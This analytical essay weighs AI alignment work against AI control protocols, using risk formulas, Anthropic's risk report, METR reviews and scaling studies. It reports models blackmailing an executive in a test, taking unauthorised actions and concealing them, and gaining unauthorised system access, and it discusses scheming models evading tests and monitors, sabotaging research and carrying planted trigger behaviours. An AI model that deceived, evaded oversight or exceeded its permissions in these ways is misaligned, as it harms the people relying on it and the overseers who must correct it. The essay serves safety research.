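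The last column of the table shows how much the two measures overlap. When the chance of scheming is 20%, the control protocol lowers the risk by 0.050 on its own, but by only 0.030 if the company already has the alignment measure. AI companies already give their models some alignment training, so they usually need the smaller figure.

### What alignment tests count

It would be easy to put both measures on one chart if alignment tests measured *s*, but they don't. They usually count how often a model misbehaves in situations that researchers have set up. If scheming models misbehave in the test at a rate *d* and other models at a rate *h*, the expected result is

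*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

A scheming model has a good reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so *d* could be close to zero. Suppose it is zero and *h* is 10%. With a 20% chance of scheming, the expected rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If a bad training method raised the chance of scheming to 50%, the expected rate would fall to 5%, which would look like progress. But with the values of *c* and *e* from the first example, the total risk would rise from 0.108 to 0.255.

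Few training methods are likely to be that bad. The more practical problem is how to convert a drop in misbehaviour into a cut in *s*. OpenAI's rule-based training cut o3's covert actions by 97% in one set of tests, but cut deception by only 55% in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. Neither figure measures scheming. If we treat each as a cut in *s*, starting from 20% and leaving *c* and *e* unchanged, the first lowers the total risk to 0.013 and the second to 0.054. If the training only taught the model to hide its scheming, the risk stays at 0.108. The invented control protocol lowered the risk to 0.058, so the training could be far better than the protocol, about as good, or useless.

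A safety score depends just as much on the situation tested. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a test set in a fictional company. Anthropic later changed its training, and in May 2026 it announced that several newer models had never attempted blackmail in the original test, but warned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results. A follow-up study used new scenarios, and in one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them.

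Neither result measures how likely a model is to scheme. The zero came from a scenario that had been public for months, and the 19 out of 20 came from one that researchers had picked because it brought out failures. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model in scenarios of this kind can't support a general ranking of models by safety.

Anthropic has made a similar point about its own claims. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, describes a research post according to which the company calls a model safer than the one before when it does better on a set of tests that people designed. Results can change if a multiple-choice question is made open-ended or its answer options are reordered. A model may also handle the first message of a conversation well and go wrong by the fifth.

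Control tests can also give distorted scores if the red team is weak or the tasks are easy, but a better red team brings the score closer to *c*. Adding questions to an alignment test doesn't necessarily bring its score closer to *s*, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next.

### How much a clean result says about scheming

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows what a researcher would need to know. Suppose the researcher puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20% before an alignment test, and a model that isn't scheming passes 90% of the time. The table gives the chance that the model is scheming, given that it passes.

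| How often a scheming model would pass | Chance of scheming after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 99% | 22% |

The test is very informative in the first row and almost uninformative in the second. In the third, passing is weak evidence that the model *is* scheming, because an honest model is more likely to fail by mistake. The test's value therefore depends on how well a scheming model could hide, which researchers can't measure directly because they have no confirmed cases of models that developed scheming on their own. They can train models to misbehave, but these may be much clumsier than a model that developed hidden goals by itself.

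Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how one company handles this in practice. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic divides the risk by kind of misalignment and multiplies several factors for each kind. The table lists Anthropic's claims about each factor.

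| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | How much harm to expect | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | No separate claim | Low | Likely |

The middle row is the closest to *s* × *c*. Anthropic is less confident that it would stop the harm than that this kind of misalignment is absent, so the argument relies mostly on the absence of misalignment, which is harder to test.

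The evidence for "very unlikely" is indirect. Earlier models had similar training, and Anthropic found nothing of the kind in them. When Anthropic trained models to be misaligned, their behaviour was easy to notice. But according to the LessWrong essay, a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face has made Anthropic less sure of this argument. Anthropic also put the new models through an alignment assessment, which it considers robust even if models can tell they are being tested.

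All of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if the models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. The LessWrong essay therefore calls this the report's most important claim. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment could be wrong if the models have stronger covert capabilities, or are more aware of tests, than it believes.

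### METR's different reason for the same verdict

METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict but not with most of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them once they had seen examples left out of the public version.

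METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

Limited capability lowers *c*, so if a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even by trying, the first term of the formula is close to zero however likely the model is to scheme. A 50% chance of scheming with a *c* of 0.1% adds 0.0005 to the total risk, and so does a 0.1% chance of scheming with a *c* of 50%. METR's agreement that the risk is low is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for *s*, and it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's alignment training works.

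The two cases would also develop differently. If the models became capable enough to raise *c* from 0.1% to 10%, the first case would contribute 0.05 to the risk, a hundred times as much as before. METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold.

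A model can become both better aligned and more dangerous, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos*, an essay on an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had described that model as possibly its best-aligned so far and the one whose alignment failures would be most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. If the chance of scheming fell from 10% to 5% while *c* rose from 10% to 30%, an alignment test would show only the improvement, even though the risk from scheming would rise from 0.010 to 0.015.

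### Counting harm from models that aren't scheming

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that even the last term in the formula, *e*, is hard to measure, although a model with no secret goals has no reason to hide its mistakes. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

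Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search covered all kinds of transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Neither rate is an estimate of *e*, because none of the incidents was a catastrophe and the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

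Someone also has to decide which term an incident belongs to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If that is right, the incidents are evidence about *e*, because the models were trying too hard to finish their assigned task. An incident caused by a hidden goal would be evidence about *s*, but its transcript might look much the same.

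### When both measures fail together

The combined figure of 0.034 for the two measures came from multiplying a 12% chance of scheming by a *c* of 0.25. This assumes that the control protocol works as well against the schemers that remain after alignment training as against schemers in general, which could easily be wrong.

Suppose the original 20% chance of scheming was an 8% chance of a clumsy schemer plus a 12% chance of a subtle one. With the control protocol in place, a clumsy schemer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a subtle one has a 35% chance, which gives the 25% average found in the control test. If the alignment measure removes only clumsy schemers, it cuts the chance of scheming by 40%, but any remaining schemer is subtle, so the right value for *c* is 0.35. The total risk with both measures is then 0.046 instead of 0.034, and the control protocol reduces the risk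 left after alignment by 0.018 instead of 0.030.

The error can also go the other way. If the alignment measure removed 8 points of the subtle kind and left the clumsy ones, the total risk with both measures would be only 0.026. The error comes from using a value for *c* that researchers measured on a different mix of models, not from the formula, which is correct in every case.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask to what extent alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. They start from "defence in depth", the practice in nuclear safety and other fields of using several protections so that one can fail without causing an accident. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. But if they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time,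 so having ten is no safer than having one.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems that collude with each other. They found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share almost all their weaknesses. Scheming that emerges early in training could defeat all seven techniques except debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

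Dung and Mai base these judgements on reasoning and published research, with no new experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. They are also slightly inconsistent about one of those five techniques, which they mark as not vulnerable to early scheming in their summary table but say may be vulnerable in the discussion.

They also find that the three techniques with the most weaknesses in common have a low safety tax, while the two with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and a method in which people break every task into smaller ones, have a high one. A company that always picks the measure with the smallest loss of usefulness may therefore end up with protections that fail together. Those protections would look much safer than they are on a chart that scores each measure separately.

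Dung and Mai suggest prioritizing techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if they fail more often. Suppose a company has a protection that fails 10% of the time and can add one more. The first candidate fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing protection also fails, so the pair fails 5% of the time. The second candidate fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing protection, so it is the better choice despite its worse score, because the pair fails only 2% of the time.

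They left control and monitoring out of the comparison, though they consider both promising additions because these methods differ so much from training. That seems right for some weaknesses. For instance, a control protocol doesn't depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. But a model that is very good at hiding its intentions might pass an alignment test and also look harmless to a monitor.

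This sort of shared cause affects risk estimates even before anything fails. If researchers think a model is equally likely to be good or bad at concealment, they might estimate that *s* is 2% and *c* is 10% if it is bad, and that *s* is 38% and *c* is 90% if it is good. The averages are 20% and 50%, and multiplying them gives a risk from scheming of 0.10. The correct figure is the average of 0.02 × 0.1 and 0.38 × 0.9, which is 0.172, so multiplying the separate averages misses over 40% of the risk. Anthropic's assessment could contain the same error, because several of its factors depend on the claim about covert capabilities and would all get worse if that claim were false.

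### Why a conditional score may still be the better one

Control researchers can reply that these difficulties are why they assume scheming. Since *s* can't be more than 1, the risk from scheming can't be more than *c*. If a company showed that *c* was 1%, it would know that scheming added at most 1% to the total risk, even if the model was almost certainly a schemer. To get the same assurance from alignment alone, it would have to show that the chance of scheming was below 1%, and no existing test can do that.

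The conditional score also ranks control protocols correctly against each other. Two protocols that leave *s* and *e* unchanged differ only in *c*, so the one with the lower *c* has the lower total risk at any chance of scheming. But a company still needs some idea of *s* to decide how much usefulness to give up for a lower *c*.

This is a strong reply when *c* is small. But in the first example the control protocol lowered *c* only to 25%, and a limit of 25 percentage points on the risk added by scheming isn't reassuring. The reply also leaves out *e*. When the chance of scheming is 1%, scheming accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.0124 risk that remains under the control protocol. A perfect protocol could remove only that 0.0025, while halving *e* would remove about twice as much.

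So a company can use conditional scores to choose among control protocols, but if it uses them to divide its budget between control and alignment, alignment will get nothing. To divide the budget without a precise value for *s*, the company could calculate how much an alignment measure would have to reduce scheming to match the protocol. In the example, if the chance of scheming is 20%, the alignment measure has to cut it by about 46%. If the chance is 1%, the alignment measure is better than the protocol even if it has no effect on scheming, because it halves the risk from models that aren't scheming.

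## Whether today's costs will hold for stronger models

A company that divides its safety budget well for one model will soon have to divide it again for a stronger one, because safety measures' demands on the budget don't all grow at the same rate. A measure that takes up much of the budget today could later need only a small share, and one that needs little today could later exceed the whole budget.

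Early evidence on alignment training was encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models of several sizes to be more helpful and less harmful. The small models then scored lower on a wide range of standard tests than they had before this training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the questions came without worked examples, and about the same when examples were included. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

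They thought part of the reason was that larger models forget less when they learn something new. The conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm also eased as models got larger. They trained a second model to predict people's preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. When trained mainly to judge helpfulness, it did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. When trained on both kinds of data, larger versions were better at both judgements.

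Even in 2022, a model's size did not fully explain whether alignment training lowered its test scores. GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model, but it still lost points on several tests when OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, until the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training.

Two more recent papers tested released models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, though in most families of open models the larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to attack. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that differed mainly in size, and others that shared a base model but had different later training. Later training had the largest effect on safety, although models below a certain size seemed unable to learn complicated safe behaviour.

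These studies measured how safe the finished models were, which is little evidence of how much effort it took to make them safe. A large model and a small one could be equally safe even if the developer put ten times as much effort into the large one's safety, or half as much.

### A formula for the growth of effort

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring that effort directly, and found no earlier paper that had done so. The "alignment burden", *B*, is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or computing, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as

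*B* = *a* × *N*^α,

where *N* is the size of the model, *a* sets the general level of effort and α sets how fast it grows.

If the developer's budget is proportional to *N*, safety's share of it shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1. With an α of 0.6, a model 100 times as large needs about 16 times the effort, so the share becomes much smaller. With an α of 1.2, it needs about 250 times the effort, and the share becomes two and a half times as large. Canale calls this second case "alignment debt".

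The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate. Developers who enlarge a model often enlarge its training data in proportion, so pretraining compute grows roughly as *N*². If they set aside a fixed share of that compute for safety, it could cover any α up to 2.

Each estimate of the exponent α applies only to one kind of bad behaviour, one correction method and one test. A better method could lower α, and a harder test could raise it. Whether alignment gets easier with model size therefore depends on all three.

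### Four measured exponents

Canale took the first exponent from other researchers' published data on eight text classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to withstand inputs altered to cause mistakes. For each spam filter, Canale calculated how much computing this training needed to cut the success rate of altered messages to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. That computing grew as *N*^0.60, but as a share of pretraining computing it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

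For the other exponents, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Every size got the same treatment, a small LoRA add-on trained on corrective examples until the rate of bad answers reached a target. The model also had to stay within 2 points of its original score on a test of general knowledge. There were three kinds of bad answer, all tested with two-option questions:

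- False answers, where the model chooses a falsehood over the truth. The target was at most 10%.
- Risky dispositions, where it chooses answers that favour, for example, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The target was at most 5%.
- Sycophancy, where it agrees with a view that the user has just expressed. The target was at most 55%, since a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time.

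| What the training corrects | α for computing | Interval | Computing for a model 10 times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers fooled by altered inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% ones because Canale estimated several exponents at once. In the first three rows, the whole interval is below 0.9, the limit Canale set in advance for saying that size helps. The sycophancy interval includes 1, so the effort could be growing more slowly or faster than the budget.

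Total computing can rise with model size, *N*, even when the exponent is below 1. Larger models needed fewer examples, but the computing for each example grows in proportion to *N*. For risky dispositions, the number of examples fell as *N*^−0.52, so total computing rose as *N*^0.48.

The result for false answers looks better than it should because the largest model started close to the 10% target. Before the corrective training, it chose the false answer only 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest model. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. The larger models may mostly have had less to correct, rather than being easier to correct.

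Sycophancy shows why a problem's starting rate and the effort needed to correct it should be measured separately. The rate at which untrained models agreed with the user rose from 61% at the smallest size to 96% at the largest. In its first run, the largest model also took far more training to correct than the next largest. But in two further runs it needed only 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With those runs included, the estimated exponent is 0.83, but its true value is still undetermined.

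The classifier result has a different weakness. To use similar amounts of computing for every model size, the original researchers gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably made small models seem to need more computing to protect than they do, making the exponent too low.

Canale repeated the work on false answers and risky dispositions with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and both exponents were again below 1. But the result for dispositions depended on including the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which includes 1.

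### How small models can hide a growing cost

A study of small models can find that the cost falls as models grow, even if it will eventually rise. Suppose a developer has to correct two problems in a model with *N* billion parameters. The first takes 100 × *N*^0.5 units of effort and the second takes *N*^1.5.

| Size (billions) | First problem | Second problem | Total effort | Effort per billion parameters |
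| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 316 | 32 | 348 | 35 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 31,623 | 34,785 | 35 |

Someone who tested only the first two sizes would estimate an α of about 0.54 and predict a total of roughly 4,100 for the largest model. The true total is more than eight times as high. The second problem is too small to affect the estimate at small sizes, but it grows faster and eventually accounts for almost all the effort.

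Canale proves this for any sum of such terms. The slope at a given size is an average of the exponents, weighted by each problem's share of the effort, so the fastest-growing problem counts for more as models get larger. The proof doesn't cover problems that level off or disappear in large models. If there are many of those, a study of small models could overestimate the cost instead.

The Qwen2.5 results show some signs that the slope rises with model size. For risky dispositions, the exponent is 0.48 across all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up, and a curve fitted to the data has a slope of about 1 at 72 billion. For false answers, the slope at 72 billion is 1.15, with an interval from 0.04 to 2.34. Canale added these calculations after seeing the results. They are very uncertain, but they don't rule out effort growing as fast as the budget for the largest models tested.

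*B* leaves out testing, which took between 45% and 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters and up. It also leaves out the work of discovering what needs correcting, which could be the largest cost for hidden behaviour. In five models of up to 14 billion parameters, Canale planted a behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. When the corrective training included the phrase, at most 256 examples were needed to remove the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models.

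Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to frontier models. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so it isn't clear which parameter count to use for *N*. Two-option questions are also very different from the work agents do. The results are best taken as evidence that training away some visible faults needn't take up a growing share of the budget, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

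### The future price of monitoring

None of these exponents is for a control protocol. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, developers will have to do more to keep the same protection, perhaps by adding reviewers or taking on a higher monitorability tax, or else accept weaker protection. Stronger models could also be better monitors, but only if developers can trust them.

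Different growth rates could quickly reverse a ranking by cost. For example, an alignment measure might take 10% of a developer's budget and have an α of 0.6, while a control protocol that gives the same protection takes 5% but has an α of 1.2. The two would cost the same for a model 3.2 times as large as today's. For a model ten times as large, the alignment measure would take 4% of the budget and the control protocol about 8%. The α of 1.2 is invented, and without a measured figure nobody can say whether such a reversal is near.

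### The case for eight times as much alignment work

In 2026 one advocate of alignment research argued for putting about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control, because alignment work should keep helping as models become more capable. This argument is about where researchers should work, but it also depends on how the difficulty grows with capability.

The argument starts from the hope that AIs, including some that would take over if nothing stopped them, will do much of the alignment research. Control affects the risk of takeover only within a certain range of capability. Below that range, the AI is too weak to take over anyway, and above it, the safeguards no longer hold. On the advocate's made-up scale of intelligence, an AI might need 200 points to take over from a company without special safeguards and 225 if the company has some good ones, so control would matter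 for AIs between 200 and 225. Alignment work has a similar range, and the wider and higher a range is, the more useful research people can get from AIs within it.

The advocate expects control to cover only a narrow range of AIs, because every AI in that range is very capable and working against the safeguards. To widen the range, researchers would have to hold back an even stronger opponent. Alignment researchers have to deal with training methods and data instead, which the advocate thinks will get harder more slowly than models get more capable. On this view, good behaviour learned from text and examples should last until a lot of trial-and-error training wears it away.

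An α below 1 in Canale's exponents means that effort grows more slowly than model size. The exponents give some support to the advocate's case on visible faults but none on the planted behaviour, which is closer to what people fear from a scheming model.

The eightfold figure combines two guesses. The advocate thinks an extra person would do about four times as much good in alignment as in control if both fields had the same number of people. Control also seems to have fewer ideas to work on, which would run out about twice as fast. If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already in a field, the best division puts 4 × 2 = 8 times as many people in alignment as in control.

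The advocate estimates that about 180 people at established organisations work full-time on alignment and 40 on control, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Alignment would need another 140 people to reach 8 to 1 without taking anyone away from control. The advocate would prefer to draw them from other areas of safety research, such as interpretability, and doesn't think an error of a factor of two would be serious. But if alignment were only about twice as good as control with equal numbers of people, the same calculation would give 4 to 1, and there would be no reason to move anybody.

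### Replies from people who favour more control

One respondent put the right ratio at three or four to one, slightly below the advocate's estimate of the current ratio. The respondent agreed that alignment work aimed at the next few generations of models looks promising, but pointed out that AI companies already want to do much of it because it improves their products. An outsider who adds to that work may therefore change less than one who works on control. The advocate accepted this and said that if companies put 16 times as much effort into alignment as into control, people elsewhere should aim for about 5 to 1.

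Others thought control was useful over a wider range than the advocate had claimed. A model that is too weak to take over might still sabotage alignment research, and the damage could carry over to its successors. Control would then start to matter well below 200 points. Control could also make a partly aligned model more useful. In one reply's example, a model cheats on 10% of hard research tasks, and safeguards cut that to 2%. The person who gave this example favoured a ratio of two or three to one.

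The most important reply is that developers can test a control safeguard on the large model in its real setting, so they don't have to predict from small models how much usefulness it will lose. Much of today's control research is then preparation for running those tests quickly. Testing directly largely avoids the problem of the loss growing unnoticed as models get stronger, but a developer may learn that the safeguards reduce usefulness too much only after the dangerous model exists. Testing whether the safeguards work also still requires a red team good enough to stand in for that model.

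The advocate also worried that control might make models more hostile. If future models learn from text in which people treat AIs as enemies, they could come to behave like enemies. In the earlier notation for splitting the risk, a protocol that halved *c* from 0.5 to 0.25 would leave the risk from scheming unchanged if it also doubled *s* from 20% to 40%. The person who made the three-to-four estimate replied that a model so easily influenced would be too fragile to be very useful, and that training would mostly determine how it behaves. The advocate didn't think the worry justified giving up control either.

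In an earlier essay, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu recommended moving people in the opposite direction and guessed that the best division among his readers was close to half and half. Xu and the advocate agree that people should move until one more person would reduce the risk equally in either field. Their very different ratios are judgements, because nobody has measured how much risk an extra researcher removes.

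### Wentworth on the danger from later systems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that control addresses the main danger. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) divides the future into two stages: early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can speed up research, and later superintelligence. Control research is mostly about scheming in the first stage, but Wentworth thinks most of the extinction risk is in the second.

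On this view, the early systems' most important job is to work out how to align the later ones, and they could fail at it without scheming. Wentworth expects them to produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Alignment research for superintelligence is especially hard to check, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test a proposal. A company could therefore believe it had solved alignment, build one, and discover its mistake too late.

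Slop would also distort the scores that researchers use to compare safeguards. Suppose an honest model writes 100 research reports, of which 60 contain serious mistakes that reviewers miss. Counting finished tasks would put its usefulness at 100 reports, although only 40 are sound. The safety score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it measures harm from a model that is trying to do harm.

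One reader answered with made-up numbers, in which the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Spending a billion dollars on control cuts the first risk to 5%, and spending the same amount on alignment cuts the second to 98%. Humanity has to survive both stages, so its chance of survival starts at 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Control alone raises it to 0.95%, and alignment alone raises it to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both are well worth the money.

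That is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon control, since even 0.05 percentage points is a large gain when everyone's survival is at stake. But alignment gains 18 times as much for the same money, so these numbers support Wentworth's view that alignment should come first. The gap depends on how dangerous the second stage is. If its risk were 20%, the chance of survival would start at 72%. A billion dollars of control work would raise that to 76%. The same amount spent on alignment, if it cut the second-stage risk to 11%, would raise it to 80%, a gain twice as large. People who are more hopeful about superintelligence therefore have more reason to invest in control.

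The calculation also treats the two stages as separate, which leaves out the best reason for control. If the early systems are supposed to do the research that makes later ones safe, a scheming system could sabotage that research. Shlegeris, replying to Wentworth, said that getting useful research out of scheming models is part of what control is for, and thought slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the models were also scheming. If control in the reader's example also raised the chance of surviving the second stage from 1% to 1.5%, the overall chance would be about 1.4%, and control's gain would be more than half of alignment's.

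How much this matters depends on how likely early systems are to scheme. Shlegeris thought the danger was serious enough that the essay did not justify keeping control below, say, 20% of safety research. Wentworth expects scheming at that stage to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and points out that slop is already a much bigger obstacle with current models. Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their point of disagreement but that neither had yet argued it in depth.
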